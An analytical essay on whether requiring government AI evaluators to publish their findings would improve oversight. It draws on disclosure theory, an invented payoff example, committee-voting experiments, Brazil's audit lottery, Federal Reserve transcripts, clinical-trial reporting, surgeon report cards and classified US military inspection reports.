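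A government evaluator resembles a seller in that both hold information that others want. Shavell also distinguished information that only predicts a value from information that people can use to increase it, and an evaluator's findings are mostly of the second kind. For example, a bank that learns what a model can attack can repair its software. If a duty to disclose makes sellers test less, society may lose little, but it loses more if the duty makes an AI evaluator test less.

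Medicine has a similar problem, because drug companies can run trials and report only the successful ones. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models two remedies, a compulsory register of trials and a voluntary database of results. Together these can produce full transparency, because doctors who know that a trial took place can treat missing results as bad news. But companies that can no longer hide failures gain less from trials, so they run fewer of them. The model gives only qualified support to compulsory registers, mainly for cases where doctors cannot correctly anticipate whether companies will run trials.

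A public register of AI evaluations would work in the same way. Officials would have to record each test before it began, which would remove the ambiguity that Dye described but also give them a new reason not to run tests.

Officials can also keep testing but choose tests that reveal little. *Test Design* examines sellers who choose which test to take and concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. It also suggests that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for passing. A government required to publish might prefer a pass/fail test with an easy pass mark to a detailed score, while still publishing every result on time.

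### Experts who report what others expect

Publication may also change what evaluators conclude. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modelled an expert who wants to look competent to an employer. Prat showed that the employer can be worse off seeing the expert's decision rather than just its consequences, because the expert then does what people expect of an able expert and ignores private evidence that points the other way.

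Suppose most people think there is an 80 per cent chance that a new model is harmless. Half of all evaluators are able and always read the test results correctly, and the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss. If everyone reports honestly, able evaluators will report danger 20 per cent of the time and weak ones 50 per cent of the time. The probability that an evaluator is able is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, if she reports danger, and about 0.62 if she reports that the model is harmless. An evaluator who doesn't know whether she is able, and who cares about her reputation, therefore has a reason to report that the model is harmless whatever her results show.

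Seeing the consequences would correct this, because people would eventually learn who had been right. But if a finding leads a developer to halt its model, no one sees what the model would have done, so an evaluator who correctly reports that a model has crossed a pause threshold may never get the credit.

The pressure can also push evaluators towards reporting danger. If an evaluator's colleagues and future employers expect danger, she will look more competent by reporting it. Published dissents are the most exposed to this effect because they attach a name to an opinion. A rule that required only scores and methods would expose individuals less. Economists have looked for such conformity in laboratory votes and in the records of the US Federal Reserve.

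### A government's choice in numbers

A small example with invented numbers combines several of these incentives. The units are arbitrary amounts of political gain and loss to a government. Testing a domestic model gains the government 20 whatever the result, and never testing gains it 0. The chance of a bad finding is 0.3. The government loses nothing by publishing a good finding, 100 by publishing a bad one, and 40 by classifying a bad one. If officials suppress a bad finding and someone exposes them, the government loses 150, because the public learns of both the finding and the cover-up. The chance of exposure is 0.2 without a publication duty. With one it is 1, because everyone notices the missed deadline.

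Without a duty to publish, a government that tests and suppresses its findings gets 20 − (0.3 × 0.2 × 150) = 11 on average. If it classifies them instead, it gets 20 − (0.3 × 40) = 8, and if it publishes them, it gets 20 − (0.3 × 100) = −10. The table shows the same calculation under different rules.

| Rules | Test and suppress | Test and classify | Test and publish | Don't test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
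| No duty | 11 | 8 | −10 | 0 | Suppress |
| Publication duty | −25 | 8 | −10 | 0 | Classify |
| Duty, and classifying costs 120 | −25 | −16 | −10 | 0 | Stop testing |
| The same, and not testing costs 25 | −25 | −16 | −10 | −25 | Publish |

Under the publication duty, the government classifies bad findings instead of suppressing them, so the public still doesn't see them. Suppose the legislature then raises the cost of classification to 120, for example by requiring a judge's approval. Publishing becomes the cheapest way to handle a bad finding, but testing is no longer worthwhile, so the government stops testing. The country is then worse informed than it was with no rules, because officials who suppressed findings still knew them and could warn a bank in private. The government publishes only if the legislature also penalises the failure to test, for example by withholding money from a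 ministry that misses a required evaluation.

The general rule has two parts. Call the chance of a bad finding p, the value of testing V, the cost of publishing K, the cost of classifying C, the cost of exposed suppression S, the chance of exposure e and the cost of not testing N. After a bad finding, officials choose the cheapest of K, C and e × S. Before testing, they compare V + N with p times that cheapest cost, and they test only if V + N is larger. The four outcomes follow:

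- The government tests and suppresses if e × S is below both C and K, and p × e × S is below V + N. In the example, e × S is 30.
- It tests and classifies if C is below both K and e × S, and p × C is below V + N. The duty raises e × S to 150, which leaves C, at 40, as the lowest.
- It stops testing if p times the cheapest cost is above V + N. Once classifying costs 120, the cheapest cost is K, and 0.3 × 100 is more than 20.
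- It tests and publishes if K is below both C and e × S, and p × K is below V + N. In the example, any N above 10 is enough.

The government therefore publishes only if classifying the findings would leave it worse off than publishing them, not testing would harm it enough, and outsiders are likely to notice suppression. In the example, the chance of exposure has to be above K ÷ S, or two-thirds. If the duty to publish raised that chance only to 0.5, say because officials could keep calling a report a draft, the government in the last row of the table would go back to suppressing, with an average payoff of −2.5.

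The results are fragile. The next table changes only the chance of a bad finding.

| Chance of a bad finding | No duty | Publication duty | Duty, and classifying costs 120 | The same, and not testing costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Suppress (15.5) | Classify (14) | Publish (5) | Publish (5) |
| 0.3 | Suppress (11) | Classify (8) | Stop testing (0) | Publish (−10) |
| 0.6 | Suppress (2) | Stop testing (0) | Stop testing (0) | Stop testing (−25) |

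When the chance of a bad finding is 0.15, the government tests and publishes even if there is no penalty for not testing. When the chance is 0.6, the duty to publish is enough to make the government stop testing, and a penalty of 25 is too small to reverse this because it would have to exceed 40. The chance of a bad finding should rise as models become more capable, so rules that worked well for weak models could stop the testing of strong ones unless the legislature kept raising the penalty.

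### What the example leaves out

In the example, the government loses 40 by classifying a finding, but that loss depends on what voters infer. If voters learn that officials attach a classified annex only to bad findings, they can guess roughly what the finding was, and the government loses nearly as much as it would by publishing. In the example, a government under a publication duty stops testing once it would lose more than about 67 by classifying. A more suspicious public could therefore end up with less testing, even if the law did not change.

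The example also treats the chance of exposure as fixed, but leaks depend on how many people read the draft and how strongly they object. Once the chance of exposure passes about 0.27, the risk of a leak makes classifying a finding better for the government than suppressing it, even with no duty to publish. Classification also makes leaks less likely, because the leaker risks prosecution. A leak may not reveal the finding itself, and the leak about the CAISI halt did not.

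An allied evaluator could have a similar effect. If UK AISI had tested the same model and might publish, American officials would face a higher chance of exposure even without an American law requiring publication. If that chance were 0.5, they would classify the finding instead of suppressing it. They would also gain less by refusing to test, because the finding could still be published in London. But allies often share findings in confidence, and the British government might stay quiet as a favour.

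The example also assumes that testing is all or nothing, so officials cannot choose a narrower evaluation. Suppose they could run a smaller one that is worth 12 and has a 0.1 chance of a bad finding. If they publish whatever it finds, they get 12 − 10 = 2 on average. This is better for them than not testing, and better than the full evaluation they would otherwise run and publish, which gives them −10. The penalty for not testing would not prevent this narrowing unless the law specified what an evaluation had to cover.

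Finally, the example treats the government as one person making one decision. It leaves out evaluators, who might resign, soften a sentence or refuse to sign, and later years, when a minister who lost 100 because of a bad finding could replace the people who produced it.

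## Experiments on silence, open voting and published audits

The unravelling argument works only if the public assumes the worst when officials stay silent. If people are more trusting, officials gain from silence even when everyone knows that a finding exists. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to share private information with a receiver.

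Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The players also stated what they expected of each other, and many receivers trusted silence too much. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Officials who understood their public equally well would know roughly how much they could hide.

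An invented example illustrates how much that might be. Suppose the danger score from the previous section is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and everyone knows that officials hold one. If the whole public were suspicious of silence, officials would have to publish it. But suppose a share n of the public ignores the silence and assumes an average score of 5, while everyone else correctly infers the average of the hidden scores. Officials then do best by publishing scores below some cut-off t and hiding the rest. The hidden scores average (t + 10) ÷ 2, so the public's average guess is (1 − n)(t + 10) ÷ 2 + 5n. Setting that guess equal to t gives t = 10 ÷ (1 + n). If half the public ignores the silence, t is about 6.7 and officials hide the worst third of scores, but if only a tenth does, they hide the worst 9 per cent.

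A public register of tests would therefore achieve less than the theory implies, because some people would know that a result was missing and still not infer that it was unfavourable. A publication deadline may help more, since journalists could explain a missed deadline to the public.

Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when players had no repeated feedback. Governments rarely provide such feedback, which would require people to find out later what a silence had concealed. If a rule released withheld findings after, say, two years, the release would come too late for the model concerned, but people would learn how to interpret later silences.

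The game leaves out journalists, legislators and rival companies, who are suspicious by profession. A few sceptical senators may matter more to an official than the average voter does. On the other hand, receivers in the game knew that the sender was withholding something, whereas a government can leave the public unsure whether it has tested a model at all. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how people react when officials withhold AI test results.

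### Committees that vote in public

Published dissents depend on evaluators being frank with one another even though outsiders will learn who disagreed. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, studied whether committees pool their members' knowledge less well when outsiders can watch. In their Zurich experiment, 132 students each played 20 rounds in groups of three.

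In each round, a fair coin toss selected a blue or a red jar, and two of the students, the voters, had to decide which it was. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed, meaning they saw a ball that always matched the jar. Other voters saw a ball drawn from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls were the right colour, so it was the wrong colour 45 per cent of the time. Voters knew how good their own information was but not how good their partner's was. They announced a colour or stayed silent, chatted online for 90 seconds and then voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it, and blue otherwise.

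The third student, the observer, then estimated the probability that a voter was well informed, and the voter's pay rose with the estimate. Voters were therefore trying to look competent, and they earned nothing for a correct group decision in itself. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer could see.

| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | Wrong decisions when the jar was red | All wrong decisions |
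|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The votes, announcements and chat | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the observer could see only the decision, more than 90 per cent of voters told their partner how good their information was, and fewer than 1 per cent of those lied. Poorly informed voters always gave way to a partner who disagreed with them and claimed to know the answer. When the observer could see everything, only half of the voters described their information, and about half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Poorly informed voters gave way to such claims less than half the time, so the two votes split more often, and a split vote made the decision blue.

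The voters had reason to stick to the colour they had announced. Observers who could see everything rated voters who announced the wrong colour and then voted for the right one about 21 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than voters who were right both times. A rule that published evaluators' successive drafts to expose softening could create the same incentive, because it would also reveal honest changes of mind. Evaluators who feared looking incompetent might then stop changing their minds.

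A published dissent most resembles the middle row of the table, where outsiders see how each member voted but not the discussion. Under this arrangement, 19 per cent of well-informed voters in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment announced the wrong colour, whereas none did when outsiders saw only the decision. The voters who misreported seem to have withheld what they knew to stand out from a less informed partner. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that this arrangement would do no harm, because members could still be frank in private.

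If a panel of evaluators must agree unanimously before declaring that a model has crossed a pause threshold, red in the experiment corresponds to a dangerous model. On that reading, publishing the votes raised the share of missed dangers from 26 to 46 per cent and cut false alarms from 28 to 16 per cent. If the panel instead had to be unanimous to declare a model safe, the extra errors would probably be false alarms. A law that requires published votes or dissents should therefore specify what happens when the panel disagrees, taking into account that a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

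The evidence is strong for the shift between the two kinds of error but weak for a rise in errors overall. The totals differ by only about 6 points between the most secret and the most open arrangement, and each has a standard error of about 3 points. The theoretical prediction also changes if members don't know how able they are. Fehrler and Hughes note that an open committee should then do at least as well as a secret one. Evaluators probably do know which of them best understands a given test, so the experiment is probably the better guide.

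The experiment's largest limitation is that nobody in it wanted a particular answer. The students had no minister to displease by answering red, so the experiment could measure the harm done by openness but not the benefit of exposing a superior who rewrote a conclusion. The students also had no stake in the outcome, while most evaluators presumably care whether a dangerous model gets out. And the experiment made every vote public, whereas dissenters usually choose to speak out and give reasons. The effect on a real panel could well be smaller.

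### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal audits of towns came close to being an experiment on politicians whose careers were at stake. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller-General (CGU) began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for a week or two, then published the findings online and gave them to the news media and prosecutors.

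Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 of these towns, all with first-term mayors who could stand again in October 2004. The CGU released its findings on 205 towns before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Because the lottery decided the order, the later group shows how voters behaved without the information. Ferraz and Finan counted how many times each report described rigged purchasing, diverted funds or inflated bills.

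On average, mayors whose audits came out before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference within the range of chance. This average combines mayors who gained from publication with mayors who lost. In towns where reports came out before the election, voters re-elected about 53 per cent of mayors with no violations and about 20 per cent of those with three. In towns where reports came out afterwards, the figure stayed near 40 per cent almost regardless of what the auditors later found. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, publication cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points if the report listed two violations and by almost 14 if it listed three.

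Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In towns with one station, mayors lost 11 points when auditors reported two violations. In towns with local radio where auditors found no corruption, mayors gained 17 points.

The estimates for corrupt mayors are somewhat fragile. The preferred estimate leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations and is still statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. When those towns are included, a straight-line estimate shows no clear effect, but a curved one shows a drop of about 18 points at three violations, so the broad pattern probably holds.

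An AI finding would have a weaker effect on an election, because voters choose governments and a finding is about a company's model. The rewards for clean mayors may carry over better. In the previous section's numerical example, good findings gained the government nothing. If each had gained it more than about 14 units, it would have kept testing and published the bad findings too, even once classifying them became expensive. Regularly publishing reassuring results might therefore help a government tolerate the occasional alarming one. This would work only if the public had expected worse results and credited the government as well as the developer.

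### What the audits changed afterwards

By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns, visiting some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used these repeat visits to compare towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in the previously audited towns. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour also reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. Avis and colleagues think that mayors who saw an audit, whether their own or a neighbour's, came to expect another.

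Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better and found no support for this. The comparable risk under a publication duty is that a government might learn to avoid producing awkward findings. The study also found no reduction in ordinary mismanagement.

An earlier audit made legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely. In a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of legal consequences, rather than pressure from voters, accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. It is hard to attribute the fall to publication alone, because prosecutors received the reports directly and might have acted on them even if they had been secret. But the effect on neighbouring towns with local media suggests that publicity helped to warn officials there.

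In the AI case, the developer is in the mayor's position. The Brazilian results suggest that published findings could make developers more careful, provided someone has the power to act on them. CAISI's findings had no such backing in mid-2026.

The studies offer much less evidence on suppression, because the auditors worked for the federal government and reported on local politicians. A mayor who lost an election over an audit couldn't dismiss the auditors, cut their budget or classify their report. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that auditors went easier on mayors allied with higher levels of government. This is mildly encouraging, but a federal government loses far less by exposing an allied mayor than by exposing a leading AI company. The closest AI parallel is CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models.

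The lotteries ran for twelve years, until 2015, which is a long time for a programme that regularly embarrassed politicians. But those politicians had no authority over it, so its survival is weak evidence that publication protects evaluators. Its closure doesn't show that publication endangers them either, since governments close programmes for many ordinary reasons.

The design of the lottery may be more useful to an AI evaluator than the election results. The CGU drew the towns in public, with journalists and political parties invited to watch, so everyone knew which reports to expect. It also randomly selected the projects to inspect in each town, and auditors who found clear evidence of corruption outside those projects had to ask the central office before pursuing it. Random selection made it hard for officials to steer auditors away from a friendly mayor, and it would also make it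 harder to limit what AI evaluators examine.

There are too few leading AI developers for it to make sense to choose companies for testing by lottery, but a legislature could require a lottery to choose which capabilities are tested. Each quarter, a public draw might select additional dangers that an evaluator must test for, from a list that ministers could not shorten without a vote. This would also give developers less time to prepare a model for a particular test. The list would be the weak point, because officials who wanted to avoid a finding would try to keep the relevant danger off it.

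## Statistical studies of bodies that were made to publish

The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for the country's main short-term interest rate. Its members are a closer match than Brazil's auditors for evaluators who disagree about a model, because they had to publish their own arguments, while the auditors published findings about other people. The committee has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting, and it meets eight times a year.

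### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

According to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They typed up the tapes almost word for word and kept a copy of the transcripts before recording over the tapes, but members believed that no full record survived. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the transcripts existed. Greenspan feared that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed agreed to release the old transcripts and to publish new ones after five years.

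Researchers could therefore compare how the same officials spoke when they expected privacy and when they expected readers. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, did this for meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed a rate, the other members responded, and the committee then voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member objected aloud to his proposal.

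After 1993 members were less likely to object in discussion, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Their votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change. Meade and Stasavage also found that members became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour, as one would expect once outsiders could compare the two.

Even before the change, votes had revealed only part of the disagreement. Meade (2005) first reported in *The FOMC* that voting members objected to Greenspan's proposed rate 28 per cent of the time and non-voting members 34 per cent. After two other economists pointed out an error, she cut the figures to 11.8 and 19.3 per cent. The formal dissent rate was lower, at 7.5 per cent of votes. Her correction does not mention the 2008 article, which covers the same years, so it is unclear whether the error also affected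 that article's estimates.

The gap between speech and votes suggests that evaluators may disagree even when their report includes no dissent. Meade offers several possible reasons for it. Members may have thought that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or that they owed support to a chairman who had to defend the decision before Congress. They may also have objected to influence the next meeting, without feeling strongly enough to vote against the current decision. Evaluators whose director has to defend a finding to a minister would have similar reasons not to sign a dissent.

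### More preparation, less argument

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 is weak evidence of publication's effect, because economic conditions also changed, President Clinton appointed more academic economists, and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Anything that affected the whole committee would affect both groups, but newcomers have more to gain from looking competent, so they should have changed more if concern for reputation explained the change.

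They studied the 19 members who were serving in October 1993, over the four years before and after, which gave them 920 records, each covering one member at one meeting. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software that sorts vocabulary into topics to estimate what each member talked about. They analysed the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks in advance, separately from the policy discussion, in which members have to react to Greenspan's proposal and to one another.

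The table shows how much more newcomers changed than members with 20 more years in the Fed system, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| What changed | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

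Newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics in the prepared part of the meeting. In the policy discussion, they made fewer, longer statements and covered a narrower range of topics. A test with an invented change date, October 1990, found no comparable pattern, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

The evidence that members argued less is much stronger than the evidence that they dissented less. The estimated rise in newcomers' chance of not dissenting is about 3 percentage points. This estimate is based on which topics they discussed, and it loses statistical significance when the software uses 70 topics instead of 40. Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference when they ran the same comparison on the record of dissent that Meade and Stasavage compiled. They also found no clear change in dissent for the committee as a whole.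 Meade and Stasavage may still be right, since a fall in dissent that affected newcomers and veterans equally would not show up in a comparison between them.

Hansen and colleagues also asked whether better preparation outweighed the loss of argument. They treated a member as influential if colleagues later took up topics the member had raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that the benefit was probably at least as large as the harm.

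This conclusion is less certain than the others, because a newcomer who guesses what Greenspan is about to discuss would score as well as one who changes Greenspan's mind. Neither study tests whether the committee made better decisions about interest rates.

Some of the debate may also have moved outside the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the governors, who work in the same Washington buildings, one by one before a meeting. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out, so these visits do not explain the results. But an evaluator's staff usually work together every day and could easily settle a disagreement before anyone wrote it down.

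The Fed studies support publishing an AI evaluator's conclusions, scores and signed dissents, but they and the Zurich experiment suggest caution about publishing drafts and internal debate. Fed members prepared better where they could prepare, and an evaluator who expects outside readers would probably document tests more carefully. A legislature could still let an investigator see the drafts in private.

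The Fed's members were also unusually well protected. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years and regional presidents five, and the Fed publishes the transcript of a meeting only after five years. Members therefore had little reason to fear losing their post over a remark, and the studies mostly measure the fear of looking foolish. Staff at CAISI, whose head held the job for four days in April 2026, have more to fear. An AI finding would also have to come out within weeks to be useful, so publication could affect candour more than it did at the Fed.

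### A duty that most sponsors missed

The FOMC published what it had promised, but the record on clinical trials is much worse. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials, meaning the organisations that initiate and control them, to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within one year of the last patient's final check on the main outcome. Because the deadline runs from that check, a sponsor gains no time by leaving its report in draft.

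Sponsors and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. Officials settled the question in a rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the whole register as it stood on 16 September 2019.

| Trials due to report by September 2019 | Number | Share |
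|---|---|---|
| All trials due | 4,209 | 100% |
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Nothing submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion by then. They found no public record of any fine or other enforcement of the 2017 rule. An FDA analyst had told them in 2018 that the agency's goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law".

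These figures stop in September 2019, and later enforcement may have raised them. There is also no comparison group, so we cannot tell from them how many results sponsors would have posted without the law. An earlier study found that only 13 per cent of trials reported within a year, but it wrongly included some that the law did not cover. DeVito and colleagues' count of breaches is conservative because they left out any trial whose status was in doubt. A 2018 assessment put compliance with a similar European rule at about half.

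US government bodies had the lowest rate of on-time reporting of any kind of sponsor, at 31.4 per cent, or about 61 of their 194 trials. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had, after allowing for differences between their trials. To punish the government sponsors, the FDA would have had to act against other parts of the same government. CAISI would be in a similar position if the Commerce Department had to enforce a publication duty on its own evaluator, so the power to enforce has to lie elsewhere, for example with a court or with the legislators who set the budget.

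None of this shows that government sponsors were hiding bad results. DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether unfavourable results were more likely to go missing, and many sponsors may just have been disorganised. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest, which suggests that experience and staff matter a good deal. Companies tended to report by the deadline or not at all, and their overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported. This could reflect deliberate withholding or abandoned products.

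But innocent lateness makes suppression harder to detect. Suppose officials hide 5 per cent of findings by missing the publication deadline. If only 5 per cent of the other reports are late, about half of all late reports are hidden findings, and a journalist who investigates missed deadlines will often uncover suppression. If 59 per cent of the other reports are late, as in the trial register, only about 8 per cent of late reports are hidden findings, so a missed deadline is weak evidence of suppression. A publication duty therefore needs to be enforced against harmless delays as well as suspicious ones, and an evaluator needs enough staff to publish on time.

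Publicly naming late sponsors without penalising them has not obviously worked either. DeVito and colleagues run a website, updated daily, that lists every overdue trial and its sponsor. They described it in 2018, and the share of trials reported on time stayed flat after July of that year. This is weak evidence that naming sponsors has no effect, because the share might have fallen without the website. Outsiders could identify overdue trials only because sponsors had already had to list them on a register.

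The register data do not show whether a duty to report makes people run fewer tests, as the formal models suggested it might, because DeVito and colleagues counted only trials that sponsors had registered and could not count those that companies decided against. The duty was also enforced too weakly to test the theory well, since a company that expects no penalty for failing to report has little reason to avoid a trial.

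### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Report cards on heart surgeons come closer to testing whether publishing people's results changes what they do. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing patients' outcomes after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. The figures covered hospitals and, in some cases, individual surgeons. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out the dispute. Supporters expected patients to find the best surgeons and surgeons to improve. Sceptics expected surgeons to turn away the sickest patients to protect their ranking.

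Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined the question in *Is More Information Better?*, using national data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans over 65. The data showed what happened to candidates for heart surgery, including those who never had it.

Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Patients and hospitals became better matched, as supporters had wanted. But hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments, which the report cards did not cover. Overall, Dranove and colleagues found that the two states used more medical resources and that patients' health was worse, particularly among the sickest. They concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

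An invented example shows why publishing death rates would tempt a surgeon to turn away the sickest patients. Suppose she sees 80 patients with a 2 per cent risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 15 per cent risk. If she operates on all 100, she should expect 4.6 deaths, which gives a published death rate of 4.6 per cent. If she turns away the sicker 20, her published rate falls to 2 per cent, although she is no better at surgery. But if a quarter of those 20 die on a weaker treatment instead, total deaths rise to 6.6. Statisticians can reduce the temptation by adjusting the published rate for how ill the patients were, but they can't remove it, because a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that aren't in the records.

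The study covers two states that chose to adopt report cards, and mostly older patients. Its conclusion about harm applies only to the first years, and surgeons, patients and statisticians may have adapted later. It is still the clearest measured case of people responding to a published score by changing what went into it.

### Evaluators, developers and ministries

The loss of candour at the Fed is relevant to evaluators, who also make judgements together and worry about how they look. The surgeons' behaviour is more obviously relevant to developers, because the published results are about their models. A developer that expects a bad score might submit its less capable models for testing and withhold the most capable one, much as a surgeon turns away a risky patient. Nothing prevents this where access is voluntary, as it was for CAISI in 2026.

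A government that protects a leading developer may be tempted, as surgeons were, to avoid bad published results, and may have more power to do so. A ministry can narrow everything the evaluator does, whereas a surgeon can only choose patients. It can also classify a sensitive test to keep the results from being published, much as hospitals gave the sickest patients treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

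The evidence from clinical trials applies to whoever has the duty to publish. A trial's sponsor controls the test and must also release the result, even an unwelcome one. A ministry with an evaluator inside it has the same two roles, as does a developer that must publish its own safety tests. Fines or budget cuts for late publication should therefore fall on the ministry. Otherwise the evaluator would lose money for the ministry's delay as well as having its findings held back.

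A stronger publication duty would also probably mean fewer missing reports but make evaluators more selective about what they test. The sponsors who ignored the trial law had little reason to avoid running trials, whereas surgeons changed their practice because patients and colleagues paid attention to the scores. Legislators who strengthen the duty would have to monitor what evaluators choose to test.

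Legislators could count what AI evaluators leave out. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm from surgical report cards because they followed everyone who might have had surgery, and DeVito and colleagues could count missing results because the register listed the trials. The equivalent for AI would be a public list of every model above a set size or capability, with an entry for each danger named in the law showing whether anyone has tested the model for it. Officials could still decline to test a model for a particular danger, but the entry would stay blank, and legislators could ask why.

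## Published findings that were later classified: three US military cases

A drug company can post an unwelcome trial result late or leave it off the register, but only a government can make a finding an official secret. Three bodies that report on the US military released findings for years that officials later restricted: the Navy's ship inspectors, an inspector general who audited the war in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

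### Navy ships that could not fight

The Board of Inspection and Survey (INSURV), which Congress wrote into law in 1882, examines Navy ships to see whether they are fit for combat. Civilians seldom saw its reports on individual ships, but until 2008 they could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Before releasing a report, the Navy could black out people's names, classified equipment and shipbuilders' trade secrets. *Increase Navy Accountability with This One Simple Trick*, by the naval blogger CDR Salamander, reproduces a Navy Times account of how this worked.

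In spring 2008 inspection reports reached the press that found the destroyer Stout and the cruiser Chosin unfit for combat. Most of their missiles and all of their big guns would not fire, and their main radars did not work properly, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. Later that year the Navy classified the inspection reports. Officials said they did this for security, not because of the failures. The reports were still classified when Navy Times' *CNO* (2011) reported that the Navy's chief, Admiral Greenert, wanted to keep them that way.

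The timing suggests that the Navy classified its inspection reports to avoid embarrassment. It could already black out secrets before releasing a report, and the results were getting worse. Nearly 14 per cent of surface ships failed from 2005 to 2009, up from 6.2 per cent in the previous five years and 3.5 per cent in the five before that, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *New life for old ships*. Jan van Tol, a retired captain, asked what had changed in 2008, since the reports had been unclassified when the Navy faced a powerful Soviet fleet.

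Embarrassment probably played a part in the decision to classify the reports, though no document shows it and some evidence points the other way. Inspectors rated several ships unfit in most years, and Military Times' *2 ships deemed unfit for combat* (2013) quotes an official who saw no trend, because three ships had failed in fiscal 2007 and two since then. The released reports had also praised some ships, and classification hid that praise too. An enemy could also use a list of the weapons that don't work on a named ship, but that danger ends when the Navy repairs the ship, so it justifies delaying publication for months better than it justifies withholding reports for years.

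Congress took almost ten years to respond. A law of August 2018 required the board to report to the defence committees by 1 March each year, in a form "releasable to the public without further redaction". The version in the U.S. Code (2019), the official collection of federal statutes, requires a summary of the fleet's condition, the number and types of ships inspected, and trends over five years. In December 2021 Congress removed the requirement's end date and added a classified version alongside the public one, as the current U.S. Code shows. Cleared legislators could still ask for the reports when they were classified, but the law has guaranteed them a yearly report only since 2018.

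The law requires only fleet-wide figures, so it did not restore the kind of information behind the 2008 stories, which were about two ships. If 40 ships each scored 80 out of 100 and two of them then fell to 20, the average would drop only to 77, which newspapers would be unlikely to report. Similarly, a government could publish only the average danger score of the AI models it had tested, and readers would not learn that one had crossed a pause threshold.

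Still, the public reports have included some bad news. The U.S. Navy (2020) told Congress that the board's president had identified declining trends in two areas. That letter was dated 7 April, five weeks after the deadline, and the Navy sent its 2023 report about three months late. "Releasable" is also a weak requirement. Congress wrote a stronger one into another Navy reporting law, passed in December 2021, which requires the Navy to post its report online in a searchable format.

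### Afghan forces and the districts they held

Congress set up the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to audit US spending on the war. Its quarterly reports covered the strength and performance of the Afghan army and police, which the US largely funded. Most of the data came from the US military command and the NATO mission, Resolute Support, which an American general led. SIGAR could therefore publish freely only while the command supplied the data without restrictions. CAISI similarly depends on developers for models.

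Defense Daily reported that SIGAR asked the command 39 questions in its October 2017 request, and that the command classified or restricted nine of its answers. SIGAR (2017) then compiled a table of every figure it could no longer publish, with the reason and the date reporting had begun. The table has 33 entries in six groups.

| Restricted in October 2017 | Publicly reported since | New level of secrecy |
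|---|---|---|
| Casualties | January 2015, and in 2009–10 | NATO Restricted |
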